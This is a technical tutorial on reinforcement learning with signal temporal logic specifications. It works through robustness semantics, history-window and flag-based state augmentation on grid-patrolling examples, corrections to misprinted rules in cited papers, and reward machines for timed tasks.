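# Signal temporal logic specifications as objectives and constraints in reinforcement learning

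## Signal temporal logic and reinforcement learning

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's position or a battery's charge. Its formulas combine numerical thresholds with deadlines. A typical requirement is "be inside a charging station at least once every 15 minutes during a two-hour flight." Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced the logic in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for checking signals against a specification. They later gave the example of a signal x whose absolute value must always stay under 6 and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Checking a signal requires only a monitor, a procedure that reads a trajectory and returns the formula's truth value or some finer measure of how well the trajectory met the requirement.

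In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that chooses actions, improves by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Many reinforcement learning methods need no model of the system under control, so they appeal to engineers whose systems are too complicated to model well. With STL, the engineer writes down a formula and the agent learns to satisfy it. The difficulty is that the reward in standard reinforcement learning depends on the present situation, while satisfying an STL formula depends on a whole stretch of behaviour.

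### A robot on a grid

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) has a small example that is useful for learning the vocabulary. A robot moves on a four-by-four grid. Its state is the cell it occupies, represented by the cell's centre, and its nine actions are the eight compass moves and staying put. The robot goes where it intended with probability 0.93 and otherwise drifts in another direction. If it pushes against the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the probabilities and has to learn from experience.

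A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. The agent trains in episodes, which are runs of limited length from a starting state. It tries to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value. Aksaray and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so discounting has almost no effect over an episode of a dozen steps.

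Q-learning, the algorithm they used, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each move to a new state s′ with reward r, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the old entry is 0, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new cell is 2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, then the bracket comes to 2.8 and the new entry is 1.4. Once the entries have converged, the best policy picks the action with the largest entry in each state.

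The table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks so that the rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. In practice, these conditions are often not met. Aksaray and colleagues report a rate of 0.95^k in episode k, and those rates add up to only 19. By episode 100 of the 2,000 they ran on this grid, each update moves an entry about 0.6 per cent of the way to its target. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover those runs, although it is a reason to expect Q-learning to work on such problems.

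A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second expected total to an MDP. The agent must minimise one total, such as fuel burnt, while keeping the other, such as damage, at or below a threshold. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021) point out in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise between actions, whereas an ordinary finite-horizon MDP always has a deterministic best policy.

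### The language and its two readings

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality such as f(s) < d that compares a function of the current state with a constant. "Not", "and" and "or" combine predicates. The temporal operator G[a,b] φ ("always") requires φ to hold at every moment from a to b time units ahead, and F[a,b] φ ("eventually") requires φ to hold at least once in that interval.

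Most of the early work on learning restricts how deeply these operators may nest. In the version of Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, a formula has three layers:

- The outer formula Φ is F[a,b] φ or G[a,b] φ.
- The inner formula φ joins pieces of the form F[c,d] ϕ or G[c,d] ϕ with "and" and "or".
- Each ϕ is a Boolean combination of predicates and contains no temporal operator.

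So temporal operators can be nested at most two deep. That covers patrolling, recharging, and "reach the region by some deadline, then stay there for five minutes". It leaves out the stabilisation requirement on the signal x above, where an "always" contains an "eventually" that contains another "always". It also leaves out the full language's "until" operator. The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold at some moment in the interval and φ₁ to hold continuously up to that moment. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, and Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, both aim at the full language, a decade after the first Q-learning paper.

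Every formula has a Boolean interpretation, true or false, and a quantitative one called robustness, written ρ. Both are defined recursively over the formula's structure, starting from the predicates.

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) < d | the value of f at time t is below d | d minus the value of f at time t |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
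| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at one of those times at least | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |

For a predicate with the inequality the other way round, f(s) > d, the robustness is f(s) − d. (Anyone who goes to the 2026 papers for these rules should know that Bozkurt and colleagues print a maximum in the rule for "and", and that Jagabathula and colleagues swap the two subformulas in the quantitative rule for "until". Both look like misprints.)

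Suppose a signal has the values 0, 2, 5 and 3 at times 0 to 3. For F[0,3](s > 4), the margins s − 4 are −4, −2, 1 and −1. The largest is 1, so the formula holds with robustness 1. For G[0,3](s < 6), the margins 6 − s are 6, 4, 1 and 3. The smallest is 1, so this formula also holds with robustness 1. Both robustness values come from the sample at time 2. If the limit in the second formula were 4 instead of 6, the margins would be 4, 2, −1 and 1, and the robustness would be −1 even though three of the four samples are below the limit.

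*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states two theorems that make robustness useful. The first is that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Zero robustness is inconclusive. At s = 4, for example, the predicate s < 4 is false and its negation is true, but both have robustness 0. The second theorem is that if a trajectory satisfies a formula with robustness ρ, any other trajectory that stays less than ρ away from it at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the example, noise could move each of the four samples by anything less than 1 and both formulas would still hold. This guarantee requires predicates that compare the signal itself with a constant. Rewriting x < 5 as 10x < 50 multiplies the robustness by ten, but the trajectory can't tolerate any more noise than before.

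### Horizons and the patrolling formula

The horizon of a formula is the length of trajectory needed to decide whether it holds. A predicate has horizon 0, since one sample decides it. G[a,b] φ and F[a,b] φ have horizon b plus the horizon of φ. Negation doesn't change the horizon, and joining two formulas with "and" or "or" gives the longer of their horizons. Venkataraman and colleagues write the charging requirement as G[0,105] F[0,15] (position inside a charging station), with time in minutes. The bound of 105 makes the horizon 105 + 15 = 120 minutes, the length of the mission.

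The second case study of Aksaray and colleagues supplies a formula that is small enough to work through by hand:

G[0,12](F[0,2] A and F[0,2] B)

Here A is the cell with x between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, and B is the cell with x between 2 and 3 and y between 2 and 3. The cells touch at a corner, so the robot can move between them in one diagonal step. The formula requires that, for every time t from 0 to 12, the robot visits both A and B between t and t+2. Each visit requirement has horizon 2, so the inner formula, which is their conjunction, also has horizon 2. The whole formula has horizon 12 + 2 = 14. With one step per time unit, checking the formula takes 15 samples, and the inner formula must hold on each of their 13 windows of three consecutive samples.

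A robot that alternates A, B, A, B satisfies the formula. So does one that waits a step in each cell and produces A, A, B, B, A, A, because any three consecutive samples include both A and B. Three consecutive samples in A violate the formula. The centre of a cell is 0.5 from each of its sides, so no trajectory on this grid can score more than 0.5. At the centre of A, the robustness of being in B is −0.5. A single extra wait that keeps the robot in one cell for three consecutive samples, anywhere in the 15, therefore lowers the score of an otherwise perfect patrol from 0.5 to −0.5.

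### A formula known in advance

Nearly all methods in this literature start from a finished formula. The engineer knows the predicates, thresholds and deadlines before training begins and takes them to be correct, but the transition probabilities are unknown, and the agent must discover their effects. The agent, or at least its training code, must also be able to evaluate the predicates, which is why Jagabathula and colleagues assume that it can measure the full state at every step.

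Robustness gives some protection against a wrong threshold but none against a wrong deadline. If the true boundary of region A lies less than 0.5 from where the engineer put it, a patrol with robustness 0.5 still satisfies the true requirement. But if the robot actually had to visit both cells within one step of every moment instead of two, the waiting patrol A, A, B, B would fail, even though its robustness under the written formula is 0.5.

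There is evidence that people are poor at noticing such errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a given STL specification guaranteed that a team would win a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Participants could answer that it did, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed plans that lose. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants mostly recognised valid specifications but mostly missed those that permitted a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Presenting the specification in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants more familiar with formal methods did better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Most participants were not specialists, and judging what a formula guarantees in a game differs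 from writing one for a robot one knows well, so the 45 per cent does not carry over directly to engineers. Still, the study is a reason not to take a formula's correctness for granted.

In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) start with a formula template with unknown thresholds and a small set of trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. They fit the thresholds and train a policy under the resulting constraint, while a human expert labels the new trajectories that the policy produces. The template stays fixed and its temporal operators have no time bounds, so the method does not learn deadlines.

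### Two mismatches with ordinary reinforcement learning

Even with a perfect formula, Q-learning in its plain form does not apply, and Aksaray and colleagues gave two reasons.

One difficulty is that the right action depends on more than the current state. Let C be the cell directly below A and directly to the left of B, and suppose the robot is in C partway through its patrol. If it came from A, its next sample must be in B, or a window of three samples will pass without B. If it came from B, it must go to A. No fixed assignment of actions to cells can be right in both cases. The robot needs memory because noise can send it to cells like C. On a grid without noise, it could patrol forever without memory by always going from A to B and from B to A.

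The best action also depends on the time remaining, even for a formula with no nesting. Aksaray and colleagues consider F[0,T](x > 3) with the agent at x = 2 and the region not yet visited. One step before the deadline, the agent has to head straight for the region. At time 0 it has time to move away first, and the best policy may do so. With a nested formula, the policy needs both the recent history and the remaining time. The remedies all add information to the agent's state, such as the last τ states (the τ-MDP of Aksaray and colleagues) or one counter, called a flag, for each temporal subformula (Venkataraman and colleagues).

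The other mismatch concerns the reward. Q-learning maximises an expected sum with one term per step. Satisfaction and robustness are properties of the whole trajectory, and neither has a value until the trajectory is as long as the formula's horizon. For an outer F the robustness is the maximum of the inner formula's robustness over time, and for an outer G it is the minimum. If the step margins are added up instead, an agent that maximises the sum can prefer a trajectory that violates the formula to one that satisfies it. The earlier signal 0, 2, 5, 3 satisfies F[0,3](s > 4), and its margins add up to −6. A signal that stays at 3 for all four steps violates the formula, but its margins add up to −4. The earlier signal also satisfies G[0,3](s < 6), with margins that total 14, while the signal 0, 0, 0, 7 violates it at the last step and totals 17.

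An engineer could give the whole score as a reward at the end of the episode, which is formally a sum with a single non-zero term. The final state would then have to include enough of the episode's history to determine the score, and on the patrolling task the agent would get no feedback until time 14. Aksaray and colleagues instead approximated the maximum or minimum with an expression that splits into step rewards.

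The designer must also choose whether to maximise a policy's satisfaction probability, which is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula, or its expected robustness, which gives credit for near misses. Bozkurt and colleagues decline to optimise expected robustness because it may favour policies that do very well on a few trajectories but often violate the formula. For example, suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1, while another reaches robustness 2 in 40 per cent of its runs and −0.5 in the rest. The second policy has the higher expected robustness, 0.5 against 0.1, but violates the formula in 60 per cent of its runs.

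### Linear temporal logic and automata

Researchers had already dealt with history dependence for an older language, linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas describe how propositions that are true or false at each step must hold over time, such as "eventually A", "always not C" or "B only after A". They contain no numerical deadlines. They are convenient for learning because software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite set of locations with rules for moving between them as propositions become true or false. For "visit A, then B", the automaton needs one location each for "nothing visited yet", "A visited" and "done". The agent adds the current location to its state, and this location records all the relevant history.

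Aksaray and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the time bounds make such a construction difficult for STL, but related translations exist. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) cites a 1996 result that turns formulas of metric interval temporal logic, a close relative of STL without the numerical predicates, into timed automata, which are automata with clocks. It also cites a 2020 translation of STL itself into a related device, the timed signal transducer. Venkataraman and colleagues' 2020 claim that STL has no graph representation, such as an automaton, to keep track of history is therefore too strong. Bozkurt and colleagues accept that these translations exist but consider the transducers a poor fit for learning, since they work on signals in continuous time and an agent usually observes the system only at separate decision times.

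When time moves in whole steps, a bounded formula doesn't need clocks. F[0,2] A means "A now, or at the next step, or at the step after that", which LTL can express with its "next" operator. The LTL version can be much longer, though. At one step per minute, the charging requirement G[0,105] F[0,15] expands into 106 clauses of 16 terms each.

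## Keeping the needed history in the agent's state

The patrolling robot in cell C can choose its next move correctly only if it remembers where it came from. Q-learning can learn the correct move if the table has separate rows for "in C, came from A" and "in C, came from B". Researchers call this state augmentation. The designer adds memory to the agent's state until the reward and the best action depend only on the current augmented state.

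### Storing the whole window

Aksaray and colleagues stored a copy of the window. For an outer formula F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, the number of samples to keep is

τ = ⌈horizon of φ / Δt⌉ + 1

where Δt is the time step and the brackets round up to a whole number. The "+ 1" is there because a stretch of two time steps contains three samples. The patrolling formula has an inner horizon of 2, so with Δt = 1 it needs τ = 3. Halving the time step to 0.5 gives τ = 5. Without nested temporal operators the inner horizon is 0, τ is 1 and the state stays as it was.

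The states of the τ-MDP are sequences of τ original states, with the newest last. If the current sequence is (B, A, C) and the robot moves to B, the oldest entry drops out and the next sequence is (A, C, B). Only the last entry of the next sequence is uncertain, and its distribution depends on C and the chosen action, as in the original MDP. The τ-MDP is therefore an MDP, and Q-learning applies to it. The agent can also evaluate the inner formula on every sequence. (A, C, B) satisfies it because it contains both regions, whereas (A, C, A) would fail.

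The oldest sample matters only for evaluating the current window. It drops out when the next sample arrives, so it does not affect which action is best. A design that assigned the reward to the transition rather than to the resulting sequence could therefore store only τ − 1 samples.

An episode starts with no history. Aksaray and colleagues fill the missing entries with an empty symbol. The τ-MDP in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead starts with τ copies of the start state. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) also use copies of the start state in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*. These copies can make a task look complete when it isn't, for example when the robot has to stay in a region for 50 steps and starts the episode there. Ikemoto and Ushio always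 start their robot outside the target regions, so they avoid this problem.

The stored window doesn't include the time step. The policies of Aksaray and colleagues choose an action from this window alone, so they can't behave differently as the deadline approaches. This probably does little harm on the patrolling task, because the right behaviour is much the same throughout. Kalagarla and colleagues also let the policy depend on the time step, which multiplies the number of situations to learn by the length of the episode.

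### How many histories there are

A system with m states has m^τ sequences of length τ, so the 16-cell patrolling grid with τ = 3 has 16³ = 4,096. Most of these are impossible because the robot moves at most one cell per step. Aksaray and colleagues count 676 possible sequences.

Counting the possible three-cell paths confirms the figure of 676. From a corner cell the robot can be in 4 cells at the next step (including the corner itself), from any other edge cell in 6, and from an interior cell in 9. It could have come from the same number of cells, so the number of three-cell paths through a given middle cell is 4², 6² or 9². With 4 corners, 8 other edge cells and 4 interior cells, the total is 4 × 16 + 8 × 36 + 4 × 81 = 676.

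The count m^τ is the worst case, for a system that can jump from any state to any other. On a grid, each extra sample multiplies the number of histories by somewhat less than 9, however large the grid is, so growth is still exponential. With one sample per minute, the charging requirement G[0,105] F[0,15] has a window of 16 samples, which allows about 8 × 10¹⁴ histories on a 36-cell grid with the same moves. At a million simulated moves per second, visiting each history once would take about 25 years, and Q-learning needs many visits.

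### One counter for each subformula

Most of the history in the window is irrelevant. Whether F[0,2] A holds on a window depends only on how long ago the robot was last in A, and whether G[0,2] A holds depends only on how long the robot has been in A without a break. Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the stored history with one such counter, called a flag, for each temporal subformula. The state of the resulting F-MDP consists of the current system state and the flags.

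The version that Kalagarla and colleagues published a year later is easier to follow. They assume that every subformula has the form F[0,c] ϕ or G[0,c] ϕ with the same c, and they update the flag f as follows:

- For F[0,c] ϕ, if the state at time t satisfies ϕ, the flag at time t+1 is c + 1. Otherwise it is one less than before, but never below 0. The subformula passes if the flag is above 0.
- For G[0,c] ϕ, if the state at time t satisfies ϕ, the flag at time t+1 is one more than before, but never above c + 1. Otherwise it is 0. The subformula passes only if the flag equals c + 1.

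The flag at time t covers the samples up to time t−1, so the verdict on a window arrives one step after the window's last sample. Here is F[0,2] A for a robot that is in A at time 0 and never again:

| Time | Flag | Window under judgement | A in that window? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | not yet complete | | |
| 2 | 2 | not yet complete | | |
| 3 | 1 | times 0 to 2 | yes | pass |
| 4 | 0 | times 1 to 3 | no | fail |

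Suppose the specification is G[0,2] A and the robot is in A at times 0, 1 and 2 but not at time 3. The flag is then 1, 2, 3 and 0 at times 1, 2, 3 and 4. It reaches 3 exactly when the robot has been in A for three consecutive samples.

The flags also determine what the robot should do in cell C. If it visited B, then A, then C, the flag for A is 3 and the flag for B is 2 when it arrives in C. If it visited A before B, the values are swapped. In C, the robot's next move must be into the region whose flag is 2. Two histories that end in the same cell with the same flags get the same verdicts on every later window if the same moves follow, so the agent loses nothing by treating them as one.

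Each flag has c + 2 possible values, from 0 to c + 1. (Kalagarla and colleagues print the set as 0 to c, but the state counts they report fit the larger set.) On the 16-cell grid, two flags with four values each give 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 states. A final flag with three values records whether the outer formula has held so far, which brings the total to 768, more than the 676 histories of the τ-MDP on the same grid. Some of the 768 states can't occur, such as those with the first two flags both at 3, since the robot can't be in A and B at once. Even so, flags save little or nothing with a window of only three samples.

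Flags save states when windows are longer. The charging requirement has one subformula with c = 15, so on a 36-cell grid it needs 36 × 17 = 612 states instead of 8 × 10¹⁴ histories. In general, n subformulas multiply the number of states by (c + 2)^n. This factor is polynomial in the window length, as Venkataraman and colleagues point out for their own version, but exponential in the number of subformulas. A patrol of ten regions with c = 20 has about 27 trillion combinations of flags.

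### The 2020 rule as printed

Venkataraman and colleagues scale their flags to lie between 0 and 1. For a window of τ samples, a flag can take τ values spaced 1/(τ − 1) apart, so the flag for F[0,2] A is 0, ½ or 1. This is one value fewer than in the 2021 version, because their test uses the current state as well as the flag. An F subformula passes if its flag is above 0 or the current state satisfies ϕ. A G subformula passes if its flag is 1 and the current state satisfies ϕ.

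Implementing this from the paper requires two corrections. The simpler one is to swap minimum and maximum in the rules that update the flags. When an F condition fails to hold, the printed rule sets the flag to min(f − 1/(τ − 1), 0). With τ = 3, this takes a flag of 1 straight to 0 instead of ½, and a flag of 0 to −½, which isn't an allowed value. With a maximum, the flag counts down and stops at 0. The printed rule for G has a maximum where it needs a minimum, so a single good sample takes the flag all the way to 1.

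The other problem is which state goes into the update. The surrounding text updates the flag with σ, the state the robot is leaving, but the rule itself has σ′, the state it is entering. This makes a difference of one step. The table again takes F[0,2] A with A visited only at time 0, now with the minimum and maximum corrected:

| Time | Window | Correct verdict | Update with the new state | Update with the state being left |
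|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not yet complete | | flag ½ | flag 1 |
| 2 | times 0 to 2 | pass | flag 0, fail | flag ½, pass |
| 3 | times 1 to 3 | fail | flag 0, fail | flag 0, fail |

Updating with the new state makes the test fail a window that contains a visit to A. It effectively replaces F[0,2] with F[0,1], so a patrol that waits a step in each cell (A, A, B, B) would lose reward even though it satisfies the formula. The error is more dangerous for G, because G[0,2] would pass after two good samples instead of three and reward the agent for leaving too early. Updating with the state the agent is leaving makes the test exact for both operators.

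The published results don't show which version the code used. The same paper's reachability study uses the formula F[0,6] G[0,1] (x > 4 and y > 4), which requires two consecutive samples in the target region. Venkataraman and colleagues describe it as requiring only a visit to the region, which is also what the new-state version would test. After 2,000 training episodes, their policy satisfied the formula in 498 of 500 trajectories. The grid has 36 cells and the single flag has two values, so there were only 72 augmented states.

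### The patrolling experiment

The main experiment in the 2020 paper compares the two kinds of memory on a 36-cell grid with the same motion noise as in the 2016 study. The formula is G[0,12](F[0,h] A and F[0,h] B) with h = 2, 4 or 5, so τ is 3, 5 or 6. Venkataraman and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes in each case, then generated 500 trajectories from the learned policy.

| | τ = 3 | τ = 5 | τ = 6 |
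|---|---|---|---|
| F-MDP: augmented states | 324 | 900 | 1,296 |
| τ-MDP: possible histories | 1,936 | 115,600 | 902,500 |
| F-MDP: satisfaction probability | 0.679 | 0.824 | 0.843 |
| F-MDP: training time | 6 min | 18 min | 24 min |
| τ-MDP: training time | 21 min | 290 min | out of memory |

The F-MDP sizes are 36 × τ × τ because each of the two flags has τ values. The numbers of histories come from counting paths on the grid as before. These counts, multiplied by the nine actions, match the paper's Q-table sizes of about 17,000, 1 million and 8.1 million entries.

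Satisfaction rises with τ because the task gets easier. A robot that may take five steps to get back to a region has more room for a slip than one that may take two. The 0.679 at τ = 3 is not a limit set by the noise, either. Aksaray and colleagues had reached 0.936 in 2016 on the smaller grid, with the same formula and a τ-MDP, by maximising expected robustness. So a compact state did not by itself produce a good policy. (The 2020 paper gives the first figure as 0.6794. A sample of 500 trajectories can only produce multiples of 0.002, so the figure is presumably an average over several training runs.)

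The training times are weaker evidence than they look. Q-learning updates one table entry per move, and 10,000 episodes contain the same number of moves with either kind of memory. The F-MDP's own training time also quadruples from τ = 3 to τ = 6, although the episodes hardly get longer. Most of the difference in training time must therefore come from how the MATLAB program stored and looked up states.

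The same goes for the out-of-memory failure. A table of 8.1 million numbers takes about 65 megabytes, and the laptop had 8 gigabytes of memory. But an array with room for all 36⁶ sequences, including the impossible ones, would take about 157 gigabytes, while the same array for τ = 5 would take 4.4 gigabytes and just fit. The paper doesn't say, but I guess that the program reserved the full array. A program that stored only the possible histories could have run at τ = 6.

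It would have learned very slowly, though, which is the better argument for flags. The problem statement assumes the first window is given, which leaves 12 moves in each episode, so 10,000 episodes make 120,000 updates. At τ = 6, those updates can reach at most 1.5 per cent of the τ-MDP's 8.1 million entries. The F-MDP has only 11,664 entries, so each gets about ten updates on average.

Venkataraman and colleagues directly compared the quality of learning only at τ = 3. They repeated the training 75 times, with 10,000 episodes in each run, and plotted the distribution of satisfaction probabilities for both kinds of memory. They report that the τ-MDP needed a ten times longer "episode length" to reach a similar distribution, which could mean ten times as many episodes or ten times as many steps per episode. Extra episodes could hardly have helped under the learning rate they print, which is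 the same as in the 2016 study and shrinks so fast that the table stops changing long before episode 1,000. Longer episodes would allow more updates while the rate is still high. The result favours flags on either reading, but it covers only one formula on one grid, at the window length where flags offer the least benefit.

### Flags as inputs to a neural network

A table needs a finite list of states, but Ikemoto and Ushio's simulated two-wheeled robot has a position and heading that vary continuously, so they used neural networks instead. A network takes a list of numbers as input, and a longer history lengthens that list rather than multiplying the number of cases as it would in a table. Their main task is G[0,900](F[0,99] region 1 and F[0,99] region 2), which has τ = 100. At three numbers per sample, storing the whole window takes 300 inputs, compared with 5 for the current state and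 two flags.

They treat each flag as a real number between −½ and ½. For F[0,τ−1] ϕ, the flag is ½ when the new state satisfies ϕ and otherwise falls by 1/τ per step until it reaches −½. For G[0,τ−1] ϕ, it rises by 1/τ per step up to ½ while ϕ holds, and drops to −½ as soon as ϕ fails. If the robot was last in region 1 exactly 40 steps ago, the flag for F[0,99] is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The flag is −0.49 after 99 steps, when the formula still holds over the window, and reaches −0.5 after 100 steps, when it no longer does. These updates are exact even though they use the new state, because the flag has τ + 1 possible values, one more than in the 2020 version.

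The flag still changes in steps, but the network treats it as a continuous input. A network that has learned to turn back when the flag is at −0.30 will therefore probably do something similar at −0.31, whereas an agent using a table has to learn the two cases separately. Ikemoto and Ushio centre the values on zero so that the inputs don't have a positive bias.

To test the flags, Ikemoto and Ushio trained the same algorithm on this task with and without them, ten times each with different random seeds. With the 300 raw inputs, the agent did not improve at satisfying the formula at all. With flags, it reached about the level they had set as the requirement. The difference is large, but they tested only networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Three hundred inputs is not many for a neural network, but the agent without flags had to learn from the reward alone that what mattered was the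 most recent of 100 positions to fall inside a certain square. A network designed for sequences might have managed that, and they didn't try one.

### Formulas that flags cannot handle

A flag is only useful if the agent can update it from the augmented state. Ikemoto and Ushio show that whether the agent can do so depends on where the subformula's interval ends. Suppose a window holds eight samples, numbered 0 to 7 with the newest last. For F[2,7] ϕ, the sample that enters the interval at the next step is the new state, whose distribution depends only on the current state and the action. For F[2,4] ϕ, the entering sample is the state from two steps before the current one. Neither the current state nor the flags contain it, so the Markov property fails. The agent has to store the two states before the current one as well to restore the property.

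If the interval ends one step before the window does, as in F[2,6] ϕ, the entering sample is the current state, and the flags still work. With larger gaps, the agent has to store more past states, and the design becomes more like the τ-MDP. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore restrict themselves to subformulas whose intervals all end at the window's end, though the intervals may start at different times.

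In their 2020 definition, Venkataraman and colleagues allow subformulas with different horizons but read all the flags at the same moment, which can give a wrong verdict. Take F[0,T](F[0,1] A and F[0,3] B), and suppose the robot is in B at time 0, in A at time 3, and in neither region at any other time. At time 3 both flags pass, since A appears in the last two samples and B in the last four. But the formula requires a single time t with A at t or t+1 and B somewhere from t to t+3. The robot is in A only at time 3, so t must be 2 or 3, and it is never in B after time 0, so the trajectory violates the formula.

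When the subformulas under an outer G are all joined by "and", the mismatch does little harm. Each subformula must hold at every time anyway, so only a few windows at the beginning and end are affected. The patrolling experiments were unaffected because their horizons were equal.

Deeper nesting is a bigger obstacle. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) describes both the τ-MDP and the F-MDP as limited to two temporal layers. That is true of the fragments in the original papers, but the limit isn't essential to the τ-MDP. Any inner formula with a bounded horizon can be evaluated from a long enough stored window, so an extra layer only makes the window longer. The stabilisation requirement allows 600 time units to settle and then requires 300 of staying settled, so its window would need about 900 samples at one per time unit.

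The limit does apply to flags, because updating a flag requires knowing immediately whether its condition holds. If the condition is itself temporal, its truth is known only later, and in the meantime several obligations that began at different times may be pending at once. Extra counters can solve particular cases. For G[0,T] F[0,5] G[0,3] ϕ, it would be enough to track how long ϕ has held without a break and how long ago ϕ last held for four consecutive samples. But each such pattern needs its own rule, and the published flag rules don't cover these patterns or "until".

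Flags also don't record the margins. A robot that barely enters region A sets the same flag as one that passes through its centre, so the F-MDP state shows whether a window satisfied the formula but not how robustly. Venkataraman and colleagues left robustness to future work, and a single counter would not be enough to track it. Suppose the last three margins for F[0,2] A were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The robustness is their maximum, 0.5, but at the next step the 0.5 leaves the window and the 0.3 may become the maximum, so the agent must have stored it.

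Bozkurt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that stored histories become intractable for long horizons and that compact variables work only for limited nesting. They replace both with an automaton that has a clock. Meng and colleagues instead break the formula into timed subgoals, which allows deeper nesting, but they exclude "or" and any formula in which an "always" contains an "eventually". That rules out the patrolling task, which the flag method handles with two counters.

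## Finite-state machines that track a timed formula

A set of flags is a finite memory with a fixed rule for updating it. A reward machine is a more general device of the same kind. Toro Icarte and his co-authors introduced it in 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the definition that later papers build on. A simple reward machine has:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
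- a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the events that have just occurred
- a reward for each transition.

Events are facts such as "the agent has just reached the office", and the designer supplies the code that detects them. In the running example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in the state "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the agent picks some up. Reaching the office from "has coffee" ends the episode with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward.

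This reward is not Markovian in the agent's position alone, since the same step into the office can earn 1 or 0. To fix this, the agent's state is made the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. If action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability p, it takes the pair from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the state that the rule gives for u and the events of that move. The reward depends only on u and the move. So the pairs form an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning applies to it.

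The agent also learns more from each step. The designer knows the machine's rule, so after one real step from s to s′ the training code can work out what would have happened from every other machine state and update those table entries too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these inferred transitions counterfactual experiences.

### A machine for two deadlines

An example task is "reach A within 2 steps, then B within 2 steps", where A and B don't overlap, the robot starts outside both, and the machine reads the robot's new cell after each step.

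| Machine state | New cell in A | New cell in B | New cell elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs A, 2 steps left | needs B, 2 left | needs A, 1 left | needs A, 1 left |
| needs A, 1 step left | needs B, 2 left | failed | failed |
| needs B, 2 steps left | needs B, 1 left | done | needs B, 1 left |
| needs B, 1 step left | failed | done | failed |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

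The reward is 1 on the two transitions that enter "done" from another state, and 0 everywhere else. The machine has six states, so on a 16-cell grid the agent has 96 pairs of cell and machine state to learn about. With deadlines of m and n steps, the same pattern takes m + n + 2 states.

This machine isn't quite equivalent to the obvious STL formula, F[0,2](A and F[0,2] B). Suppose the robot is in A after steps 1 and 2, somewhere else after step 3, and in B after step 4. The table starts the second countdown at the first arrival in A, so it fails this trajectory. The formula accepts it, because the visit to A at step 2 is in time and B follows two steps later. An exact machine needs a seventh state for "reached A at step 1", from which another sample in A restarts the countdown. Which machine is right depends on what the engineer meant, and writing out the table is a good way to notice the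 question. (The flag rules from the previous section don't cover this formula, because the visit to A must happen at the start of the window.)

### Why deadlines make the machine larger

The construction is routine for linear temporal logic (LTL). *Skill Machines* (2022) credits Camacho and colleagues (2019) with translating the parts of LTL that finite automata can decide into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on accepting transitions. For requirements on endless behaviour, *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that every LTL formula converts into a finite Büchi automaton, which accepts runs that take accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for "visit A, then B" has three states however long the robot takes.

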